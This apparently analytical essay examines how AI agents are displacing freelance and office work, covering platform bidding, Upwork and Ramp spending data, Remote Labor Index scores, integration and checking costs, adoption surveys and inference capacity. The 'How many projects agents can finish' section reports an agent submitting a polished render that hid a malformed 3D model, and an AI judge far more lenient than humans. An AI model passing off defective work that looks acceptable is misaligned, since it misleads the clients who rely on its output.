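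### How platforms match people to tasks

A ride-hailing platform offers each trip to nearby drivers and changes the fare to balance supply with demand. Suppose 100 people want a ride and only 80 drivers are free. If a 25% higher fare leads 10 people to take the bus and 10 more drivers to start work, everyone who still wants a ride gets one. Drivers bear the cost of this flexibility because they earn nothing while they wait.

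Machines may replace these drivers too. The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026) describes gig work as a safety net for people who have fallen out of regular employment, and reports Uber's warning that robotaxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run". But someone has to buy the robotaxis, so drivers may keep working the busiest hours for a while, as workers do beside owned robots in Fornino and Manera's model. Online freelancers lack this protection, since a client can rent an AI agent without buying anything.

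On a freelance platform, a client posts a job with a budget, freelancers bid for it, and the client weighs each bid against the bidder's reviews. Chiu and colleagues build this trade-off into their simulated market, where each bid gets the score

reputation^(1 − w) × (budget ÷ bid)^w

In the simulation, reputation runs from 0 to 1, and w, the weight on price, is usually 0.4. Suppose a freelancer with a reputation of 0.9 bids the full budget of $100. Ignoring random variation, a rival with a reputation of 0.6 has to bid less than about $54 to win. If w were 0.6, the rival could win with a bid just under $76.

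Good reviews bring more work, which brings more reviews. Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, notes that a popular freelancer's profile can attract enough jobs for a whole team. One person can't do them all, but an AI agent can do many at once. In the simulation, this lets the agents with the best reputations take a disproportionate share of the work, especially when all the jobs are alike.

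### Why firms kept most of their work in-house

Firms seem to have bought very little work through gig platforms. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data from Ramp, an American company that manages business expenses, to compare its customers' payments to freelance platforms with their payments to AI providers. According to Slashdot's *New Study Tracks How Businesses Quietly Replaced Freelancers With AI Tools*, platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr received 0.66% of these firms' spending in the last quarter of 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Ramp's customers may not be typical, and firms can also hire freelancers directly, but such a small share makes it unlikely that much office work had moved to platforms.

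One likely reason is that hiring someone for a task has costs that don't shrink with the task. The client has to choose a freelancer, explain the job and check the result. Suppose this takes a manager two and a half hours at $60 an hour, or $150. That adds 7.5% to the cost of a $2,000 job and 75% to the cost of a $200 job. An employee who already knows the firm's products and records needs much less explanation.

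Freelancers' rates also have to cover unpaid tasks, such as finding jobs and writing proposals. Latif estimates that these tasks make up about 20% of a virtual assistant's work and 35% of a freelance writer's. The figures are rough because Latif had an AI model score the tasks and then adjusted the scores by hand.

An AI agent also needs instructions and someone to check its work. But a firm can reuse those instructions for thousands of similar tasks, while each new freelancer has to learn the job. For a one-off task, renting an agent may save much less of the manager's time.

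### Freelance work after ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, let economists test whether AI replaces freelancers, because some kinds of work were much more exposed to it than others. Latif summarizes two early studies of Upwork. Xiang Hui and colleagues found that writers who still got work had 4.7% fewer jobs and earned 5.1% less a month. Jing Liu and colleagues grouped jobs by the skills they required and found that clients posted fewer jobs in writing and programming, but not in image-based work.

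Hui and colleagues found losses among designers. This may not contradict Liu and colleagues, who studied the effects of ChatGPT rather than image generators. Liu and colleagues also found that writers began bidding for programming jobs, and pointed to ChatGPT's help with code as an explanation. Freelancers can therefore change fields quickly, but they can also face new competition from others who do the same.

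Newer data suggest that the losses have continued. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, of the University of California, Los Angeles, that follows 49,610 Upwork freelancers and about 2.3 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7%. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings also became about 7.8% less predictive of who would get hired, while their hourly rates became more predictive. Clients behaved as if w in Chiu's formula had gone up.

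A 7% fall over more than three years is small for workers whom a client can drop at no cost. Simple counts of job posts show much larger falls. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, cites the data company Vollna's count of more than 2.2 million Upwork posts in 2025. Posts fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, including drops of 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level posts fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

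These counts probably overstate the effect of AI, because they also include any clients who left Upwork for other reasons. But studies that compare work more exposed to AI with work less exposed can understate it. If AI also takes jobs in the less exposed group, the difference between the groups is only part of the loss.

AI seems to have hurt small jobs most. Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. This may be partly because hiring takes time even for a small job. A client who wants a $50 poster can make a passable one with AI in less time than it takes to choose a designer, so the client may use AI even if a designer would make a better poster.

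AI has also created freelance work. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork, finds larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. According to MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), fixed budgets were about 52% higher than for other posts in the same field and month, and hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. A $500 project would become $760, while a $40 hourly rate would become $40.60. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit from a positive view of AI, and the comparison doesn't establish whether AI caused the difference or whether the people who lost small writing jobs are the ones who get the new projects.

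### Payments to freelancers and to AI companies

In Stevens's data on buyers' spending, the share that went to freelance platforms fell from 0.66% to 0.14% between the last quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

This looks like substitution, and Ramp's *AI's first substitution* explains why freelancers would be replaced first. They get no severance pay, a company can let their contracts expire, and they usually do well-defined tasks that require little knowledge of the firm. Stevens finds that at the firms most exposed to AI, each $1 drop in spending on platforms coincided with about 3 cents of extra spending on AI.

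These figures don't show that AI does the same work for 3% of the price. The 3 cents leaves out the time employees spend writing instructions and checking answers. Some firms may also have stopped wanting the work or given it to their own staff. The first year of the decline can't be due to ChatGPT, which didn't exist yet.

Replacing freelancers also seems to account for very little of the spending on AI. A firm that spends $10 million a year and matches the averages would have cut its payments to platforms from $66,000 to $14,000 and raised its payments to AI providers from nothing to $285,000. At 3 cents for each dollar saved, replacing $52,000 of freelance work would take about $1,600 of AI. Some of the other $283,000 or so probably ran AI features in products the firm sells, and some probably helped with or replaced work that employees did.

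### How many projects agents can finish

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether AI can do a freelancer's whole job, which a fall in demand doesn't show. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly collected from Upwork freelancers. The projects include architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average cost was $633.

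An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where most evaluators decide the client would. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Nearly half of all the agents' submissions were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and some contained files that wouldn't open.

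Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports these results from July 2026, alongside earlier ones:

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Better models explain only part of the increase in scores. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a $30 limit per project for the original tests. The July tests allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. They also added a second agent that criticized the work until the first one improved it. These changes make the new scores a poor measure of how much the models themselves improved. The scores are still a fair guide to what agents could do by July, because a client could make the same changes. They predate Claude Fable 5.2 and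 GPT-6.2 Astra.

An agent that usually fails can still be worth trying, because the client can hire a person if it does. Trying the agent first saves money if

chance of success × price of a person > cost of the attempt + cost of checking

For the average $633 project, a success rate of 2.5% justifies spending about $16 on the attempt and the checking, and a rate of 15.8% justifies $100. Evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge a submission, which would cost about $11 at $60 an hour. At the higher success rate, that leaves $89 for the attempt, so Fable 5 would be worth trying on a typical project if it used about half of its $150 budget, but not the whole budget. A client who knows which jobs suit agents can do much better than this average.

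Checking could also take a client longer than it took the evaluators, who had a professional's version to compare with. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure. For now, a firm that wants such work checked reliably has to pay people to do it.

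These low scores don't mean that freelancers' jobs are safe. Stevens's data show that by the time Manus managed 2.5% of projects, firms on Ramp had already cut the share of their spending that went to freelance platforms by almost four-fifths. The index tests whether an agent can finish a project alone, but a firm can drop a freelancer long before that. For example, one of its employees might write a product description with ChatGPT and fix the mistakes. The index also contains relatively little writing and programming, which AI does best.

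A high rate wouldn't mean whole professions were automated, either. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and mostly self-contained. The index leaves out work that requires talking with the client or working on a team, which is much of what employees do.

### Where people are cheap

Latif's study, published in November 2026, gives a reason to expect slower replacement. Latif argues that Kenyan freelancers charge so little that switching to AI often isn't worth the initial cost and the risk of errors. Latif surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi between January and July 2024 and interviewed 20 of them. Most were only moderately worried about AI, and 79% thought they could probably or definitely adapt their skills to new jobs if it took over part of their work.

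Suppose a freelancer in Nairobi writes an article for $18 and one in the United States charges $90. An editor who earns $40 an hour spends ten minutes checking either article, for totals of about $25 and $97. An AI agent writes the article for 50 cents, but the editor needs 45 minutes to check it, for a total of $30.50. On cost alone, the client would replace the American freelancer and keep the Kenyan one. If a better model cuts the checking to half an hour, the agent's total falls to $20.50, which is less than either freelancer's.

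Low wages can therefore delay replacement, but in this example they do so only because checking is expensive. Renting removes most of the initial cost of the technology, which weakens that part of Latif's argument. The cost of errors remains, but it falls as the agents improve.

The evidence for the delay is also weak. Latif didn't measure how wages affect the use of AI, and the survey reached only people who were still freelancing. One web developer, whom Latif calls Theo, said in March 2024 that clients had tried AI for writing, found problems with the quality and still needed people to edit the text. By the end of September he was struggling to find the kind of work he used to do.

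Latif's model of which jobs are at risk also fits the market data poorly. It rates writers as the least vulnerable of four occupations, largely because AI can speed up their unpaid tasks. But writers were the most worried of the four groups, and writing jobs on Upwork fell by almost a third in 2025, according to Vollna's count.

Freelancers who use AI can also displace other freelancers. Jasper, who runs a small web design firm, told Latif that his team used to build three websites a month and now builds three a week. Unless clients order about four times as many websites, there will be less work for other designers, even if no client ever uses an agent.

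### From freelancers to employees

AI will probably replace employees more slowly than freelance markets suggest, because employees are harder to let go and their jobs combine many tasks, some of which an agent can't do. Sierra, a virtual assistant with a long-term job at an American company, used to answer customers. When the company automated that task, it moved her to handling the requests the AI couldn't resolve. A freelancer hired only to answer customers would have had no other work there to move to.

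But the same data can miss a lot of replacement inside firms. Many tasks never reach a platform because explaining them to an outsider would take longer than doing them, or because they involve confidential records. Suppose an employee spends five minutes on each of 20 supplier questions a day. No firm would hire a freelancer for each question. At $30 an hour, that time costs $50 a day, while an agent that already has access to the firm's records might answer the questions for 52 cents each, or about $10 a day.

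If its answers needed no checking, the agent would save about $9,900 over 250 working days, enough to pay back a $10,000 set-up in about a year. The number of job posts on Upwork would not fall. The firm might not lay anyone off either, since the employee would at first have an extra hour and 40 minutes a day for other work.

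## What early agent deployments show, and which costs remain

A firm can stop paying for AI agents within minutes, but it can't recover what it spent integrating them into its work. Whether renting them is profitable therefore depends on how much work the firm can give them.

### What a firm pays for

Usage fees are only part of what agents cost. Before a firm uses agents to process invoices, for example, somebody has to connect the agents to its records, decide which cases should go to a person, and test the agents on old invoices to see what mistakes they make. Once the agents are working, somebody has to check the results, and the firm has to pay for the mistakes that the checks miss.

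| Cost | When the firm pays it | What the firm saves by stopping the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Usage fees | With each invoice | Everything, unless it committed to a minimum |
| Data access | Before the start, plus upkeep | The upkeep |
| New procedures and training | Mostly before the start | Almost nothing |
| Testing | Before the start, and again for each new model | Future tests |
| Error checking | With each invoice | The checkers' time, if they have other work or leave |
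| Liability | When a mistake comes to light | Nothing for past mistakes |

Most of these costs are at least partly sunk. Liability can outlast the contract. If an agent pays the wrong supplier in March, the firm may face a claim in December, long after it has canceled the service.

Let F be the set-up cost, s the saving on each task after usage fees, checking and mistakes, and n the number of tasks the agents will do before the firm has to redo the set-up. Using agents pays if

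s × n > F

A clerk costs $4.80 an invoice, plus 30 cents for mistakes, for a total of $5.10. Suppose an agent costs 52 cents an invoice in fees, $1 for two minutes of a person's checking, and an average of 58 cents for mistakes the checker misses, for a total of $2.10. The saving per invoice, s, is then $3. If the set-up costs $60,000 and lasts three years, the firm breaks even at 20,000 invoices in that time.

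A large firm with 125,000 invoices a year recovers its set-up cost in about two months and saves more than $1 million over the three years. A small firm with 3,000 invoices a year saves $27,000, less than half of its set-up cost. A better model can't change the small firm's decision, because even agents that were free, never made a mistake and needed no checking would save it $45,900, which is still less than the set-up cost. The small firm needs a cheaper set-up, such as an agent that comes ready to use with its accounting software. If that cut the set-up cost, F, to $5,000, the firm would come out $22,000 ahead.

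### When a vision system is worth building

Set-up costs of this kind could rule out a lot of automation. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated how much they could rule out for computer vision, which is AI that interprets images. They identified 414 tasks in American businesses that computer vision might do, such as inspecting products at the end of an assembly line. They asked people who knew each task how accurate a worker has to be, then estimated what a system that accurate would cost. Their main estimate assumes that a system lasts five years and costs $1,765,000 for engineering and $242,840 a year for maintenance, plus data and computing.

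In one study's example, a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system could save the bakery about $14,000 a year, but maintenance alone would cost 17 times as much. At those wages and the study's 5% discount rate, a bakery would need about 220 bakers for the savings to cover the engineering and maintenance.

Vision tasks made up 1.6% of pay in American businesses, and firms would have found it worthwhile to automate only 23% of that. With free data, free computing and a small engineering team, that share would rise to 49%. Many firms don't have enough of any one task to make automating it worthwhile.

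The result is very different if firms can share a system. If one system for each task served the whole economy, it would be worth building for tasks that account for 88% of the pay. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that vendors would get close to this soon. Vendors would have to persuade thousands of firms, many of which wouldn't want to share their data. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays also might not recognize cancer in an ultrasound.

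*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a newer study by some of the same researchers, finds an even wider gap. It assumes that firms can automate part of a task. The last few points of accuracy are by far the most expensive, so a firm may do best to automate most of a task and leave the rest to people. Firms that build their own systems would automate work that accounts for 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks, mostly by automating tasks in part. If all the firms in an industry group shared a system, the figure would be 96.7%. The newer method counts only the part of each task that the system takes over, so the 10.8% doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive since 2024. Because vision tasks are a small part of work, the automated tasks would account for less than 4% of all pay even with sharing across the whole economy.

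The AI market has since moved toward shared models. A firm that wants to automate its invoices can now rent a general model instead of building its own, and the vendor spreads the training costs over all its customers. Svanberg and colleagues thought general models were unlikely to replace specialized ones entirely, though they noted that language skills carry over between settings better than vision does.

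But the estimates for shared systems compare workers' pay with the cost of developing and running one system, so they leave out most of what each customer spends to start using it. If the bakery had to spend $20,000 on cameras and new routines, it would recover the money in less than a year and a half. If it had to spend $100,000, it wouldn't recover the money within five years, however cheap the shared system was. Because firms can rent AI, they no longer have to weigh most of the cost of building it, and the cost of integration now largely determines how much of its potential they will use.

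### Intangible investment and the J-curve

Economists use the term "intangible investment" for spending on things like procedures, training and organized data. This spending creates lasting, nonphysical assets that a firm usually can't sell.

Suppose two of the ten clerks spend a year writing down how to handle unusual invoices and testing agents. The other eight process 100,000 invoices instead of the usual 125,000, so output per clerk, counting all ten, falls from 12,500 to 10,000. The two clerks' $120,000 of labor has produced something useful, but the department records it as an ordinary running cost. The next year, three people and the agents process all 125,000 invoices, and output per person rises to about 41,700. Measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J, a pattern Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021 as the productivity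 J-curve.

A firm at the bottom of the J-curve seems to be getting nothing from AI, and so does a firm for which AI doesn't work. Until the improvement arrives, people can therefore use the J-curve to excuse almost any disappointing result.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) think Denmark was in such a dip in late 2024. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect strongly, including accountants, office clerks and software developers. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 7% of workers used them every day. Where employers encouraged their use, supplied company chatbots and trained people, 28% did, and 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Employers who expected to benefit may have been more likely to make this effort, so the effort may not explain the whole difference.

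About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active programs had taken on new tasks because of AI, compared with 8% of users elsewhere. These tasks included checking AI's output and fitting AI tools into existing work. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks.

### Checking as the scarce input

Firms have to pay for checking agents' work for as long as they use them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time. Verification therefore becomes the scarce input that limits how much useful work firms can get from agents.

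In the invoice example, if usage fees fell by 90%, from 52 cents to about 5 cents, the agent's total cost per invoice would fall by only 22%, from $2.10 to $1.63. Nearly all of the remaining cost would come from checking and missed mistakes.

Checking also limits elasticity. If each invoice takes two minutes to check, 1,000 invoices a day require about four checkers, and 10,000 require 42. The firm can add the agents within minutes, but it may need weeks to find 38 more checkers.

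The firm could instead check less. Suppose checking costs $1 an invoice and prevents mistakes that would cost the firm 80 cents and its suppliers 70 cents. Checking is worthwhile overall, but the firm saves 20 cents an invoice by skipping it. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push many firms toward unverified work for this reason, and they favor liability rules that make firms pay for the harm. If the firm in the example were liable for the full $1.50, it would check.

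Another option is to have AI check AI. Catalini and colleagues warn that two models can share blind spots and create false confidence. For example, the AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on freelance projects was much more lenient than people were.

Their argument is theoretical, and it depends most on the assumption that checking can't get much cheaper. Checking has already become cheaper for some work. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, and programmers can run automatic tests on code. An invoice agent could show the matching order beside each payment and highlight any differences, which might cut the checking time from two minutes to 30 seconds. Checking is more likely to stay expensive where mistakes take months to appear or where people disagree about what a good result is. As Catalini and colleagues point out, the first AI products to spread widely produced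 things people could judge in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code.

### Whether agents can do the integration

Agents can already do part of the set-up, such as writing the software that connects two systems, converting old records and drafting tests. In a small example of such data work, Willison (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to turn the U.S. Census Bureau's spreadsheets into a chart of AI use by firm size, with a break where the survey question had changed (*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

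Suppose $35,000 of the $60,000 set-up goes to software and testing, and $25,000 to new procedures, agreements with suppliers and training. If agents cut the software and testing cost by 80%, the total falls to $32,000 and the firm breaks even at about 10,700 invoices instead of 20,000. A firm with 4,000 invoices a year would now use agents, because it processes 12,000 in three years, but the firm with 3,000 a year still wouldn't. Most of the remaining cost comes from decisions and agreements between people, which faster programming does little to speed up.

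There is little evidence on how much integration work agents do in practice. The Danish surveys show people taking on these tasks, but the surveys date from before capable agents were common. Still, agents doing this work could weaken the argument about integration costs more than any other development. AT&T took decades to automate partly because so many of its activities depended on operators. If agents could rework all the connected tasks at once, those dependencies would cause much less delay.

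### How many firms use AI, and for how much

The most regular evidence on speed comes from a U.S. Census Bureau survey that asks businesses about their AI use every two weeks. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, which raised the figure to about 18%. On this broader question, use rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. It was 25.0% by November 1, after the Bureau replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the question.

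Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well. In early 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) reports that use in June matched those plans. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between December and May, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later. Actual use by October was only slightly higher. So adoption has been quick but steady, with no sudden rush that firms failed to foresee.

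In Willison's averages for the period up to October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. The break-even formula predicts this gap, since a large firm can spread the same set-up cost over more tasks. But large firms also have more departments in which someone might use AI, so they would be somewhat more likely to use it even if set-up were free.

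These figures count any use of AI, and most of it is still limited. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes responses to a longer set of Census questions from the winter of 2025–2026. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in no more than three business functions, and 66% used it only to help with tasks that people still did. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. About 10% of the businesses the Census Bureau contacted responded, so the results could be biased if firms that use AI were more or less willing to answer than other firms.

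When the Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0% reported a decrease, 2.3% an increase and 95.7% no change, according to Tabarrok. These are percentages of firms, not workers, so they don't show how many jobs were lost or added.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms were more likely to report job losses if they used AI in more business functions or had invested more in changing their operations to use it. Once the researchers accounted for this, workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link to job losses. An employee with a chatbot may save time without changing how many people the firm needs, while a firm that has rebuilt a process around AI is better able to run it with fewer people. Integration is costly, which slows the replacement of workers, but it is probably also what makes replacement possible.

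Other surveys produce very different adoption rates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms using AI at the end of 2025, according to Census data, with the roughly 41% of individuals who reported using generative AI for work. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three. The firms in the Census data also report little effect on jobs so far.

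### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records can reveal changes that managers don't attribute to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from ADP, a large American payroll company. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could do.

They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (89 workers for every 100 in 2022, rather than 110). This gap was 15% in July 2025. More experienced workers had no comparable gap.

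Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask its model Claude to do, which separate conversations in which Claude does a task for the user from those in which it helps the user do it. Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where Claude more often did the task, while employment was flat or growing where it more often helped. These data are a useful check on measures that only estimate what AI could do, but they cover one company's customers and can't show whether anyone lost work because of those conversations.

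The gap opened mostly because firms hired fewer young people; a rise in dismissals contributed much less. This pattern fits Oi's theory, in which past training protects current workers but not the people who would have replaced them. It also fits the idea that renting lets firms automate in small steps.

AI may still not be the cause of the divergence between occupations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. It shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But it persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it has kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

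Humlum and Vestergaard raise a more serious doubt. They find a similar decline for young workers in exposed occupations in Denmark, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. They also used official records up to December 2024 to compare chatbot users with similar non-users, and ruled out average effects of more than 2% on earnings or hours. Danish employers can hire and dismiss people about as cheaply as American ones, so strict labor laws don't explain the result.

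A comparison between firms could miss some effects of AI. A firm might stop hiring because it expects to use AI later, or because it has lost business to a competitor that already uses it. But if chatbots were directly replacing junior staff, firms that promoted chatbot use should have hired fewer junior staff, and they didn't. The Danish study is the better evidence about cause, at least for chatbots in their first two years. It provides little evidence about agents that work through a whole task on their own, and the American gap has grown since the Danish data ended.

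### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Employers' announcements give a more dramatic picture. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reports that employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October. They blamed AI for 20,992 of these, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. From January to November, they blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of all those announced.

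A count that can grow sixteenfold in a month probably depends on a few large announcements and can't be a good measure of how fast AI is replacing people. It also includes cuts that are only planned. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, for instance, intends to use automation to cut its supply-chain staff by 20% to 30% by 2030, which means many of those jobs will exist for years.

The job cuts blamed on AI in 2026 are also small compared with normal turnover, at about 1% of the jobs that American private employers eliminate in an average year. Svanberg and colleagues cite official figures showing that these employers eliminated 11% of their jobs a year on average from 2017 to 2019, which is well over ten million jobs. Announced cuts for all reasons were 41% lower in the first 11 months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years,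 report says* (2026). The job market weakened in November, when employers cut 6,000 jobs instead of adding the expected 90,000, but unemployment was only 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

Employers also have reasons to exaggerate AI's role. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that it hired too many people or is losing customers. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labor-data company Lightcast argue that an employer's plan should name the work that AI will change. This is a sensible test because a firm that has actually handed a task to AI should know which one.

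The payments company Block only partly passes this test. In February 2026 it announced plans to cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, credited AI tools that let smaller teams do more. But Block had roughly tripled its staff between 2019 and 2022, so it may have had good reason to shrink anyway. Cutting so many jobs at once also looks more like a company-wide reorganization than a gradual handover of tasks that agents could already do well.

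Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that it had reduced its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because agents were answering many of the questions. Support suits agents well because a company gets huge numbers of similar questions and customers usually complain if an answer is wrong. But Salesforce sells such agents, so it has an obvious interest in their success. It also said it had moved hundreds of support workers to other jobs, and some other firms that replaced support staff have since hired people again.

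Challenger's count may also understate AI's effect on jobs. A company worried about its reputation may blame the economy for cuts that AI made possible, and one that stops filling vacancies announces nothing. If most of the change comes through hiring, as the payroll data suggest, the count will miss most of it even when employers are honest.

### Faster than the cloud, at least on the way up

AI use in general is spreading faster than cloud computing did. Between November 2025 and October 2026, the share of American firms using AI rose at a rate of about eight percentage points a year. The share of European firms using the cloud rose by about three points a year. These figures come from different countries and survey questions, but the gap is large. Humlum and Vestergaard cite research by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming showing that workers took up AI chatbots faster than any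 earlier technology, including personal computers.

The comparison with computers partly supports the idea that equipment costs slow adoption. An office worker in 1983 needed an employer willing to buy a computer, whereas one in 2023 could open a chatbot on a computer already on the desk. But this comparison is about how soon people tried each technology. Replacing workers takes more integration and appears to be slower, since few firms report job losses and most use AI in only a few parts of the business. None of these surveys separates agents from simpler AI tools, so it is still uncertain how fast agents are spreading.

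It is also unclear whether firms use agents less when they have less work. Agents can disband when a project ends, as the team that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem did. For everyday business, the available figures mostly rise, but they show only the net change. If 12 firms in 100 start using AI and five stop, the survey shows a rise of seven. It also misses reductions by firms that keep using AI, such as a firm that halves the number of invoices its agents process.

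Apparent declines in AI use can also mislead. In September 2025, a widely shared chart seemed to show large American firms giving up AI, with use falling from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Use was about 30% by February 2026, according to Willison's figures on the broader question, and above 40% by October. The broader wording explains part of the jump from 12% to 30%, but not the rise after February.

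A recession would be a much better test. American unemployment has been below 5% since September 2021, so firms have so far used agents only in fairly good times. In a slump, a firm that pays for agents by the invoice should spend less on them as soon as orders fall. But it might also dismiss its remaining clerks and give their work to the agents, so its use of agents would rise while its business shrank. Vendors' daily usage records, matched with their customers' order volumes, could show which happens.

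## Why AI labor is elastic for one firm and scarce for all

A firm can double its AI agents tonight because few other firms are trying to do the same. Concluding that all firms could do so at once would be a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of each member of a group is true of the whole.

Suppose ten firms share a data center that can run 100 agents, and each firm uses nine. If one firm doubles to 18, the total rises from 90 to 99 and every firm still gets the agents it wants. If all ten double, they need 180 agents, and 80 of those can't run. The provider has to raise prices, make customers wait or limit what each firm can use. Firms as a group can't use more agents than the installed inference compute can run, and adding more compute takes years.

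### From memory chips to electricity

An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Few companies can make either part, or do the advanced packaging that joins them. The finished chips need servers, a building, cooling and electricity. A new chip or memory plant usually takes several years to reach full output. A large data center can take a year or two to build, and a connection to the power grid sometimes takes longer.

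A shortage at any of these steps holds up the rest. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than processors, limited AI chip production in 2025. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of this memory to estimate how many chips the industry can make through 2027.

Memory matters so much because the chips have to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, each time they write a token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* works this out for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips. Under ideal conditions, and with 8,000 tokens of input per user, the time to write 1,000 tokens for each of B users is about

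868 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Reading the parameters takes 868 milliseconds, and one reading serves every user at once. The rack therefore needs about 869 milliseconds for one user and 918 for 100 users, only 6% longer. Adding users raises total output until there are about 870 of them. If each user has 25,000 tokens of input, that limit falls to about 130 users. Agents build up long histories as they work, so they use capacity much faster than short chats do.

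Supply is growing quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run agents has grown faster, by 4.6 times in a year. Raw computing power grew only 2.6 times over the same period, but agents also benefit from faster memory and faster connections between chips.

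Demand may be growing even faster. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that token use was rising about tenfold a year. If capacity were twice demand today and these rates continued, demand would overtake capacity in about 11 months. The demand figure is rough, though, because it mixes tokens from large and small models, and more efficient models let providers serve more customers with the same chips.

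### How many agents the chips can run

To compare agents with workers, we can convert a data center's capacity into full-time working hours:

full-time workers = chips × share used for agents × agents per chip × average use × (168 ÷ 40)

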